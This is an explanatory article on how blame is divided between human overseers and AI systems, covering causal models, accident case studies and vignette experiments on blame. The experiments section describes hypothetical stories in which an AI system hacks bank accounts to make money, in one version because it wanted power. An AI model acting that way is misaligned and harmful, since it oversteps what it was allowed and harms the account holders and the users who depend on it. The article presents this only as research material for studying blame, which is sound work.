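# Graded responsibility measures for dividing blame between human overseers and AI systems

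## What is being divided, and between whom?

A graded responsibility measure is a rule for computing how much responsibility someone or something bears for an outcome, usually as a number between 0 and 1. Most such measures come from computer scientists' work on causation, game theory or engineering research on automation. They are awkward to apply to supervised AI. For example, software might draft a hospital's medication orders for a pharmacist to approve. If a wrong order reaches a patient, the hospital has to decide how much of the blame belongs to the pharmacist, how much to whoever built or bought the software, and whether any can belong to the software itself.

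*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines human oversight as supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or its outcomes. An overseer, then, is a person who must approve, monitor or be ready to stop what an AI system does. The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the Act requires overseers to be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the system, and override its output. With consumer chatbots, much of this job falls to ordinary users, whom the companies advise to check important answers themselves.

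### Four meanings of "responsible"

A responsibility score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of responsibility it measures. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished the kinds with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes and analyzes in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always blamed the winter storms. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and in a separate civil case he was held liable for the lives and property lost. He is also morally responsible for the deaths.

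*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI. It defines causal responsibility as having been a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or most important one. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties of a position, and legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Moral responsibility requires that the actor caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. The actor deserves blame if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

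Small changes to the captain's story show that a person or thing can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. If the ship had reached port, he would still have failed in his role but would have caused no deaths. If the rumours that he was insane had been true, he would still have wrecked the ship, but he would not have been morally to blame and probably would not have been convicted. If the storms helped to sink the ship, they were a cause, as he was, but they cannot be prosecuted.

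On this scheme, an AI system is much like the storm. It can cause harm and have tasks, but it cannot owe a duty or deserve blame. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. They also argue that an AI system is not a moral agent, since it cannot choose not to act as it does.

The kinds of responsibility also depend on one another. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both legal liability and moral responsibility, and a legal duty as necessary for liability, but neither is enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it but is probably not to blame. Several of the graded measures start from causation, and a high causal score makes someone a candidate for blame without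 showing that she deserves any.

A person can also have a duty but very little causal influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, which proposes one of the measures, list several ways this happens to people who work with automation. An operator may lack the authority that her role demands. She may have the authority but be unable to use it because the system is too opaque. Or she may be free to override everything and still hardly change the odds of a bad outcome, because of how often she and the machine err. Douer and Meyer warn that the law may nonetheless treat her as fully responsible. Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

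### Parties and forms of oversight

Several parties are involved when an AI output does harm. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes the names for two of them, "deployer" and "provider", from the AI Act. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider (the more familiar word is "developer") develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service. The other parties are the overseer, her employer and the AI system itself. In the pharmacy, the hospital is both employer and deployer, but if an agency supplied the pharmacist, the two would be separate organisations with separate duties. Companies and hospitals, unlike AI systems, are legal persons and can owe duties and pay damages. Under vicarious liability, a court can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong.

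An overseer's contribution depends on her place in the process. Baum and Laux's main distinction is between a gate and a switch. If nothing takes effect until the overseer acts, she is a gate, or a "human in the loop". If the system runs by default and she can step in to stop or change it, she is a switch, usually called a "human on the loop". A system that waits for her approval can look almost identical on a screen to one that gives her a short time to veto before it acts, but she is a gate in the first and a switch in the second. A mandatory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine.

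A person may instead review the system's work afterwards, from daily logs or a weekly audit. The reviewer can change the system's future behavior but can do nothing about outputs that have already taken effect. If outputs are held until the review, Baum and Laux treat the arrangement as a slower form of live monitoring. Or a person may set limits in advance and leave the system to work within them.

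Approving each action is the oldest and simplest of these arrangements, but it is becoming impractical for AI agents, which carry out long strings of actions by themselves. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence at dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would use up the time the agent was meant to save, while occasionally checking overall patterns would be too coarse to protect, for instance, the confidentiality of a particular letter. They propose that she write the rules beforehand, including when the agent must consult her, then inspect the results and revise the rules. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* likewise expects periodic review to become more common as agents spread.

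Requiring a person's approval helps in dividing blame because it makes her causal role clear: there would be no output without her act. But she may not have exercised any judgement. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone with the preparation and the real capacity to intervene. By their stricter definition, a person who clicks "approve" all day without looking is in the loop but is not an overseer.

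### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers have argued that when a machine does harm, there may be nobody responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people answer only for what they control. If an ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, the operator answers for the results, and if it does not, the manufacturer does. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because neither party can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can fairly reply that the elevator had altered its own parameters since installation. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar case about an autonomous weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have disclosed that the weapon could choose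 wrong targets, the commander did not control its choice, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer makes no sense. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to bear the blame themselves.

Writers disagree about whether a human checker would close the gap. Porter and colleagues describe clinicians serving as the final safeguard behind AI decision-support tools, so people evidently do find a use for a machine with an expert checking it. Matthias was therefore too quick to dismiss the idea in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, where he argues that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to verify every diagnosis. Sparrow grants that human approval avoids the problem for a while, but adds that a pilot who fires on a target an AI system has labelled hostile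 is relying on a judgement she did not make. The same worry applies to a pharmacist reading a plausible draft. Porter and colleagues hold that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions somewhere in the system's life, unless it can simply disappear. This dispute matters for dividing blame because, if there are real gaps, the human shares of responsibility for a harm need not add up to the whole.

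### Causal models and but-for causes

Many of the measures begin with a causal model, a set of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry, such models are used to predict the effects of interventions and to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces the method with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, and let M be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the forest burns. Suppose the wood is so wet that a fire needs both. Then

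F = min(L, M),

the smaller of the two values, which is 1 only when both are 1. The equals sign works in one direction, like an instruction in a computer program: L and M fix F, and a fire that starts in some other way does not make lightning strike.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. If the lightning and the match both occurred and the forest burned, we can work out what would have happened without the match by setting M to 0, keeping L at 1, and computing F again. F is then 0, so the match was a but-for cause of the fire. Under this test, which lawyers use widely, A is a cause of B if B would not have occurred had A not occurred (*Mathematical Explanations*, 2024). The same calculation with L set to 0 and M kept at 1 shows that the lightning was also a but-for cause.

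If the wood is dry, either source is enough to start the fire, and the equation becomes F = max(L, M), the larger of the two values. When both are present, setting just one of them to 0 leaves F at 1, so neither passes the but-for test, even though together they burned down the forest. Much of the later work on causation, including Halpern's, tries to fix this problem.

Anyone who applies a causal measure to a monitor first has to decide whether to give her inaction its own variable. If pressing the stop button would have prevented the harm, her failure to press it passes the but-for test. Yet Baum and Laux hold that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the particular output.

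Such choices are unavoidable. Halpern remarks that if a model of a man's lung cancer contains no variable for smoking, smoking cannot be a cause in that model. He considers it a merit of the approach that it shifts the argument to which model best represents the world, which lawyers often argue about anyway. Omissions are more serious when the model is used to assign blame. If an investigator's model of a hospital accident has variables for the pharmacist and the software but none for staffing, it will assign no responsibility to the people who set the staffing levels.

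### The pharmacy case

The figures in this example are invented. An AI system drafts medication orders in a hospital, and a pharmacist must approve or reject each one before it takes effect. One draft in a hundred is wrong. The system marks 2% of its drafts as uncertain, and 30% of the marked drafts are wrong. A careful check by the pharmacist catches 70% of wrong drafts, marked or not. If she approves a wrong draft, it harms a patient.

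Over 10,000 drafts, with a careful check of every one, the figures work out like this:

| | Drafts | Wrong | Caught by a careful check | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked uncertain | 200 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Not marked | 9,800 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The marks are informative but far from complete. A marked draft has a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with about 0.4% (one in 245) for an unmarked draft, but 40 of the 100 errors are in unmarked drafts. A pharmacist who carefully checks only the marked drafts, and catches nothing when glancing at the others, misses 58 errors, and would still miss 30 if they checked every draft carefully.

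One day she approves a wrong draft and a patient comes to harm. Let W be 1 if the draft is wrong, A be 1 if she approves it, and H be 1 if the patient comes to harm. Then H = min(W, A), the same structure as in the wet forest example. The patient would have been unharmed if the draft had been right or if she had rejected it, so the wrong draft and the approval are both but-for causes, and the test cannot rank them.

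If she approved the draft without a careful check, her approval and the missing check have to be assessed separately as causes of the harm. A careful check might not have prevented it. Halpern handles this kind of chance by putting it into a background variable, which here would record whether the error was of a kind that a careful check catches. If it was, the missing check is a but-for cause of the harm. If it was not, she would have approved the draft anyway, so the missing check made no difference, though her approval is still a but-for cause. An investigator can seldom tell which kind of error it was, and may only be able to say that a careful check had, for example, a 70% chance of catching it.

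## Do human operators take the blame when automated systems fail?

After several well-known accidents, officials and the press put much of the blame on the people running an automated system, although those people had controlled only part of what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that the operator in these cases becomes a "moral crumple zone", who takes most of the moral and legal blame for the failure while people still think the technology is sound. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest person.

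Elish says that people may, intentionally or not, misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control, and she expects this mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicized accident. She does not claim that operators are innocent or that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. She studies how the public perceives blame, particularly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside, though she thinks that press coverage and accident reports can carry public perceptions into the law. In historical case studies, she retells accidents from official reports and existing histories, then compares these accounts with what newspapers and broadcasters said at the time.

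### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that draws heat from the reactor's primary coolant. The automation responded as its designers had planned, shutting down the reactor and starting backup pumps within seconds. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. The backup pumps could not deliver water because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

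The operators could see very little of this. No indicator in the control room showed the closed valves, and no gauge directly showed the level of cooling water. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. With alarms going off, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining pumps, overriding the automation. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

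A presidential commission found "systemic" problems behind the accident and made better control-room design one of its central recommendations. It also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures," the accident would have been a minor incident. By then, newspapers had already blamed the operators. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it primarily on human error. An Associated Press story about a later official report did the same in its headline and first paragraph, and mentioned poor control-room design only at the end.

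Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. Shutting off the pumps and the jammed valve were probably both but-for causes of the meltdown. She objects that "human error" in accounts of such accidents usually means the operator's error. This leaves out the designers, who provided no direct gauge for the water level, and the managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

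### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Normally, the plane's computers override any command that would make it stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. But ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves with no protection against a stall.

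To recover from a stall, a pilot has to point the nose down, but one of the two junior pilots pulled it up. The other tried to correct him, but the controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped once the angle became extreme, because the computer treated the reading as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

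French accident investigators concluded that the frozen sensors started the sequence of events and that the crew's responses led to the crash. They also listed training and how the system gave feedback among the causes. Elish finds that American coverage focused on the pilots. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

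Elish also uses the crash to explain why blame in aviation tends to fall on the pilot. Automation does most of the flying, so pilots get less practice, yet they must take over in the situations it cannot manage. US regulations nevertheless make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Certification rules also direct blame toward the pilot, because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the only malfunction the rules recognize is the pilot's. Such arrangements can be criticized using Porter and colleagues' argument that a role has to be practically achievable with the support available. Their example of a role that fails this test is taking over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

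Even so, Flight 447 is weaker evidence for Elish's argument than Three Mile Island. She grants that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, and that they had enough information to react, although she thinks the system made that information hard for them to use. The official investigators also attributed the crash to a much wider range of causes than the newspapers did, so most of the distortion she documents is in the press. Airbus and Air France also both later stood trial for manslaughter in Paris.

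### Safety drivers and Tesla drivers

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The car could act without the approval of the safety driver at the wheel, but her job was to watch it and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an assessment that this braking would have stopped the car in time. The system gave the driver almost no warning, but she had a view of the road and working brakes.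 Video from inside the car showed her looking down just before the crash, and police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television show on her phone.

Early coverage was about a robot car that had killed someone. Once the video came out, attention moved to the driver, and Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. In its final report, in November 2019, the NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of drivers, its failure to do enough about the inattention that automation encourages, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk.

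The criminal law treated the parties less evenly. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), a digest of research, describes the carmaker, the software's developer and the state as having held no responsibility for the accident. That is roughly true of criminal punishment, but the NTSB had publicly faulted Uber and Arizona a year earlier.

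The courts punished only the person nearest the crash, and Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. But that job was to watch the road throughout the drive, not to take over instantly when asked, and she wasn't watching. It is therefore hard to argue that she deserved no blame. A more plausible complaint is that her share was too large compared with Uber's, though we can't tell from the accident alone how large it should have been.

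In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a crash between a driver and Tesla. In 2019 the driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, reached for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver, who had kept his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla, and awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The driver got the larger share, as Elish might have expected. Juries do not have to show how they arrive at such percentages.

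### The Minab school strike

It is much harder to tell what the human overseers did in the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence from many feeds, suggests targets and lets staff plan a strike in minutes.

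The school building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, according to the legal and security journal Just Security, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. By 2026, publicly available satellite images showed that the building was in civilian use. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as military, and officers at US Central Command used that data to create the coordinates, The New York Times (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the military's preliminary findings. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but according to the technology news site The Decoder, which drew on a *Los Angeles Times* report, the analyst's note was overlooked and the relevant computer systems did not communicate with each other.

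Accounts differ about AI's role. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame the people who build and maintain target lists. The base was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, and human reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. Bloomberg's later investigation, as EconoTimes summarizes it, found that Maven had included the school's site in its recommendations for the first day of the war and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much. It also found that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. These accounts are compatible, since Maven could have recommended a site that was already on an old list, and neither suggests that the software ordered the attack.

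The reviewers' share of the blame depends on facts that are still not public, such as how long they had, which images they saw and whether they would have rejected the target without Maven's recommendation. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The Pentagon's investigation was still unpublished on November 26, when O'Connor (2026) published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information, and no older photographs to compare, would have had little reason to doubt the target. They would be in the position of a pharmacist who can check a drafted dose properly and still approve an error because the chart gives the wrong weight.

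Devitt (2022) expects society to punish the operators after incidents of civilian harm in war, while those who create and maintain the decision systems face little accountability. Devitt also argues that a poorly informed person is morally blameworthy only if she kept herself from being better informed. By that standard, most of the blame for Minab would move from the reviewers to whoever let the records go out of date or cut the civilian-harm staff.

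So far, the public argument has not gone as Devitt expects. GZERO Media observes that AI became the focus of blame before there was evidence that the military had used it in this strike. A later headline in International Business Times UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), also singles out AI, although the outlet's own summary of the unreleased review lists reliance on AI as one factor alongside outdated intelligence and reduced staffing. Officials have tended to direct blame away from AI. The former officials O'Connor cites say the AI-supported systems in the war largely did what their programmers intended, and that the humans may have been unable to keep up. These accounts focus less on the reviewers, who were the nearest humans, than on either the software or the analysts who supplied its data.

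### How common is the pattern?

Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed a series of commands too quickly, the machine could deliver a dose but display that it had not, so she would deliver another. The *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "computer mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish thinks the timing mattered, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, except that patients felt pain.

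Boeing is a more recent case of a manufacturer taking the blame. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unsafe at any AUC* how business pressure led the company to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX. Pilots did not learn how the plane differed from an earlier version. After two fatal crashes, regulators grounded the planes, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the US aviation regulator. Pilots were at the controls in both crashes, so the presence of a human operator is evidently not enough to shield a manufacturer from blame.

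Drawing on the study of disasters, Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents often happen when every component works as intended, and that investigators should generally assume operators acted in good faith on the information they had. This is sensible advice for preventing accidents, because it leads investigators to examine the whole organization, but it is less useful for dividing blame. The assumption fits the control room operators at Three Mile Island well, but it fits poorly in the case of a safety driver who was looking at her phone.

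Each side has only a handful of chosen cases, so nobody can say how often operators take more than their share of the blame. Incident databases ought to help, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to use one. It analyzed how developers and deployers responded to incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories, covering 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Companies more often commented because a journalist or regulator had asked, and in those comments they frequently blamed a user or another company. When a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers could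 tailor the model to their own practice. That shifts responsibility to the hospital, though not necessarily to the nurse or doctor who read the alert.

Companies were not more likely to respond when it was obvious who was responsible. A single organization had both built and deployed the system in about 45% of all the incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues stress that the figures describe only the database. The database depends on English-language media, which favor surprising stories, and a few prolific contributors submitted many of the reports. More importantly for Elish's claim, the figures count company responses and don't measure whom the public, the courts or the investigators blamed.

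*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) sorts incidents by fault using a rule that its researchers devised. Under this rule, developers are responsible for an incident if it resulted from a trait that they deliberately gave the system and workers did not want, but not if both groups wanted the trait. The rule is a proposal about whom to blame, so applying it does not show whom people actually blamed.

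To test Elish's idea properly, researchers would have to select accidents without knowing who took the blame, record how much blame each party received, and compare that with a separate estimate of how much control each party had. The last step is the difficult one. Elish can show that reporters overlooked the designers of a control room, but showing that the operators took too much of the blame requires some idea of how much they deserved.

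## Whom do people blame when a human and an AI fail together?

Experiments avoid part of this problem. A researcher can write two versions of the same accident, change only whether one party is a person or a machine, and compare how much blame readers assign. If readers blame the person more than the machine, the difference can't come from what that party did, because it did the same thing in both versions. In most of these studies, researchers pay people online to read and rate short invented stories called vignettes.

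### Cars with two drivers

The early experiments were about cars. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck after neither the Tesla's driver nor the software braked, and the driver was killed. The press focused on a rumor that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but no evidence for it turned up. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* whether this focus on the driver was a fluke or a sign of how people generally judge such crashes.

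In the first study, 786 Americans read about a car with two drivers. One drives, and the other monitors and steps in if the first makes a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine, which gives four kinds of car. Each participant read about one kind of car and two crashes, both of which killed a pedestrian. In one crash, the driver was on a safe course until the monitor wrongly took over. In the other, the driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing. Participants rated each party's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings because they were so similar.

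After a wrong takeover, participants blamed the monitor heavily, whether it was a human (87 when the driver was a machine) or a machine (84 when the driver was a human). When both parties had failed, the ratings looked like this:

| Driver | Monitor | Rating of driver | Rating of monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

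In the arrangement closest to AI oversight, where a machine drives and a human monitors it, participants rated the human's blame at 73 and the machine's at 57. They gave a human monitor almost the same rating, 74, for failing to correct another human, so they did not blame the monitor more for working with a machine. They did blame the machine less when it worked with a human.

The human monitor can still be worse off when she is paired with a machine. The ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, but a jury like the one in *Benavides v. Tesla* has to divide 100% between the parties. If it did so in proportion to these ratings, her share would be 50% alongside a human driver and 56% alongside a machine, even though people did not blame her more.

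A second study, with 779 participants, added cars with only one driver, human or machine. When a fully automated car hit the pedestrian, the car or its maker got a blame rating of 76, the same as a human driving alone. With a human monitor on board, the machine's rating fell to about 60. The passenger in the fully automated car got 33 despite having no part in the driving, and the maker of an ordinary car got 36 for a human driver's mistake. Participants therefore seem to have given everyone in the story some blame, so the passenger's rating is not clear evidence of a crumple zone.

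The published version, by Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020), reports five studies, and the size of the effect varies widely among them. When both parties erred, the human's rating was about 17 points above the machine's in the first two studies. The gap was 11 points in a fourth study, with 375 participants, but only 4 points in a study where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. In the largest study, with 2,000 participants, it was under 3 points. The direction was the same each time, but the effect may be much weaker than the first results suggest. Its cause is also unclear. Participants had rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine as the weaker driver.

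Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the differences may look small on a 100-point scale. The difficulty of the situation mattered much more. In the second study, average blame per story fell from about 73 for mistakes in simple situations to 47 in complex ones. Participants also expected more mistakes from the machines, so the extra blame did not come from disappointed high expectations. They may have been holding machines to a stricter standard.

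The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues' stories had a single driver, so there was no human to share the machine's blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, draws the same conclusion from the two papers. For human oversight, the relevant comparison is the one where a human and a machine share control of the car.

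### Drivers with no time to react

Awad and colleagues' participants did not have to consider whether the monitor could realistically have stepped in, which Elish's argument depends on. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, came closer to testing this. They told 250 licensed drivers about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. She failed, and the car crashed.

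Participants read one of five versions. In one, Robyn was paying full attention. In the other four, she was distracted either for a few seconds or for longer, and either by choice, for example to look for a podcast, or because her mind had wandered. Participants rated how aware she was and whether she could have taken control, then rated how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were.

Participants put most of the responsibility on Robyn. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below hers on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. Participants recognized that distraction made her less aware and less able to take over, but how able they judged her to be had no detectable effect on how responsible they held her. Whether she had chosen the distraction also made no difference.

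Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because research on automation has repeatedly found that people who supervise a machine for long periods lose track of what is happening. Their argument is good when the driver's mind wanders, which is hard to prevent, but less convincing when she listens to a podcast. Many participants argued that Robyn had agreed to supervise the car and then had not done so. On that view, her reduced ability is what she did wrong, so it does not excuse her. The researchers never told participants outright that an attentive driver would have had too little time, though that would have been a cleaner test. The few participants who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, did hold her less responsible. Perhaps more would have done so if the researchers had told them about the evidence on supervision.

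### Sharing a mistake with an AI colleague

Newer experiments study offices rather than cars. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. In each story, a two-member team at a bank processed loan applications, and an investigation found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The human's teammate was either a human colleague or an AI system, and the stories did not indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two, so assigning more to one meant assigning less to the other.

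The human's share was larger with an AI teammate in every study:

| Whom participants judged | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves (study 1) | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| An employee, serious harm (study 2) | 51 | about 65 | 0.71 |
| An employee, minor harm (study 2) | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| Themselves (study 3) | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| An employee (study 4) | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |
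| Themselves (study 4) | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Participants took a little less than half of the blame when they worked with a human colleague, but between 48% and 59% when they worked with an AI. This is surprising because people usually shift blame away from themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, and in study 2 this accounted statistically for a little under half of the difference. Participants' beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain it. But participants rated autonomy just after they had assigned responsibility, on a similar slider, so they may have chosen their ratings partly to justify their earlier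 answers. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning that they did not publicly commit to their analyses in advance.

A bigger difficulty is that the slider let participants blame only the two teammates, not the bank, the manager who set up the team or the company that built the system. Nyilasy and colleagues say the right answer would have been an even split, since participants knew nothing to distinguish the teammates. That holds for two humans, but if an AI system cannot deserve blame, as Porter and colleagues argue, then a participant who wants to blame anyone has to move the slider toward the human. So although the studies clearly show that people treat an AI teammate differently from a human one, they are weaker evidence that people treat the human unfairly.

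### Who chose the harmful act

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had participants rate each party separately, from 0 to 100, instead of using the slider. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45.

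A second study, with about 160 participants, varied which decisions the user and the AI made. When the user told the AI to hack the banks, the ratings reversed, with 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user set only the goal of making money, the AI got 74 and the user 50. The figures hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal, because it wanted power. Participants gave the higher rating to whichever party had chosen the harmful means, so people do not automatically put most of the blame on the nearest human.

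The researchers next swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Comparing the two studies shows how much blame each kind of party got for doing the same thing:

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked banks as told | 87 | 47 |
| Only asked the other to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Was asked to make money and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

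The human got 20 to 40 points more in every row. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as bound by its instructions and a human as able to refuse. This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' account. However, an AI that orders a person to rob banks is unusual, and participants may have judged the person harshly for listening to it.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, had earlier found a smaller difference of the same kind. Their 513 participants read about "Jarvis", described as an employee, a company or a robot, who uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Participants generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee, but whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when heavy rain prevented any harm. This difference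 was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and was not significant when it didn't know. Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that once somebody is hurt, people look for a human to hold responsible.

If that is right, it matters which humans are in the story. Carro and Lagnado tested this by adding the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and the user had asked the AI to make money and then left it unsupervised. This is their only story about a failure of supervision. Participants saw the developer as a major cause. They rated the user lower than participants had in the earlier version without a developer, but rated the AI about the same.

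A final study got a similar result without adding a person. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. This lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28 in the version where she had asked only for money. Participants could have rated every party highly, but they seem to have divided responsibility among whoever or whatever the story named. These results suggest that leaving designers and managers out of a story, as the press coverage Elish criticizes often did, could raise the operator's share of blame even among readers with no prejudice against operators.

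### Disagreement over whether machines can be blamed
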